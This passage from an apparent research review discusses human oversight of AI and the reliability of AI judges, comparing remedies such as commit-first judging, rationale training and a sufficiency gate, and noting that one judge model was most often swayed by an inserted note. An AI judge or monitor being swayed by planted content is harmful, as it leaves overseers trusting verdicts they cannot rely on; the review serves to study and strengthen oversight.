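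An earlier experiment had found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they had more than one exchange with the model. Their explanation is that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues say their negative results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, and don't claim that human oversight can't work.

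### How the remedies compare

Commit-first judging had by far the largest measured effect. It nearly eliminated false positives in Zhou's tests, but those tests covered only arithmetic and small judges. Training judges on their reasons, as RationaleRM and DeCert do, raised accuracy by about 2 to 9 percentage points over training on verdicts alone, though extra training data contributed to the gain. Checks added at the time of judging had the weakest results. The sufficiency gate saved two correct verdicts in a hundred, and listing the evidence first had mixed results with Xu's judges.

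We can't rank the methods from these numbers, because they measure different errors on different tasks. None of these studies compares any two of the three approaches on the same judge and the same cases. Such an experiment would test each method with the same judge on the same candidates with known answers, include a control that uses the same amount of computation for repeated ordinary judging, and count both kinds of error.

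There is even less evidence on the strongest judges. Only Xu's experiment tested an added step on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent models in any of these tests. Brown and colleagues didn't try their remedies on Opus 4.7, the judge most often swayed by the note.
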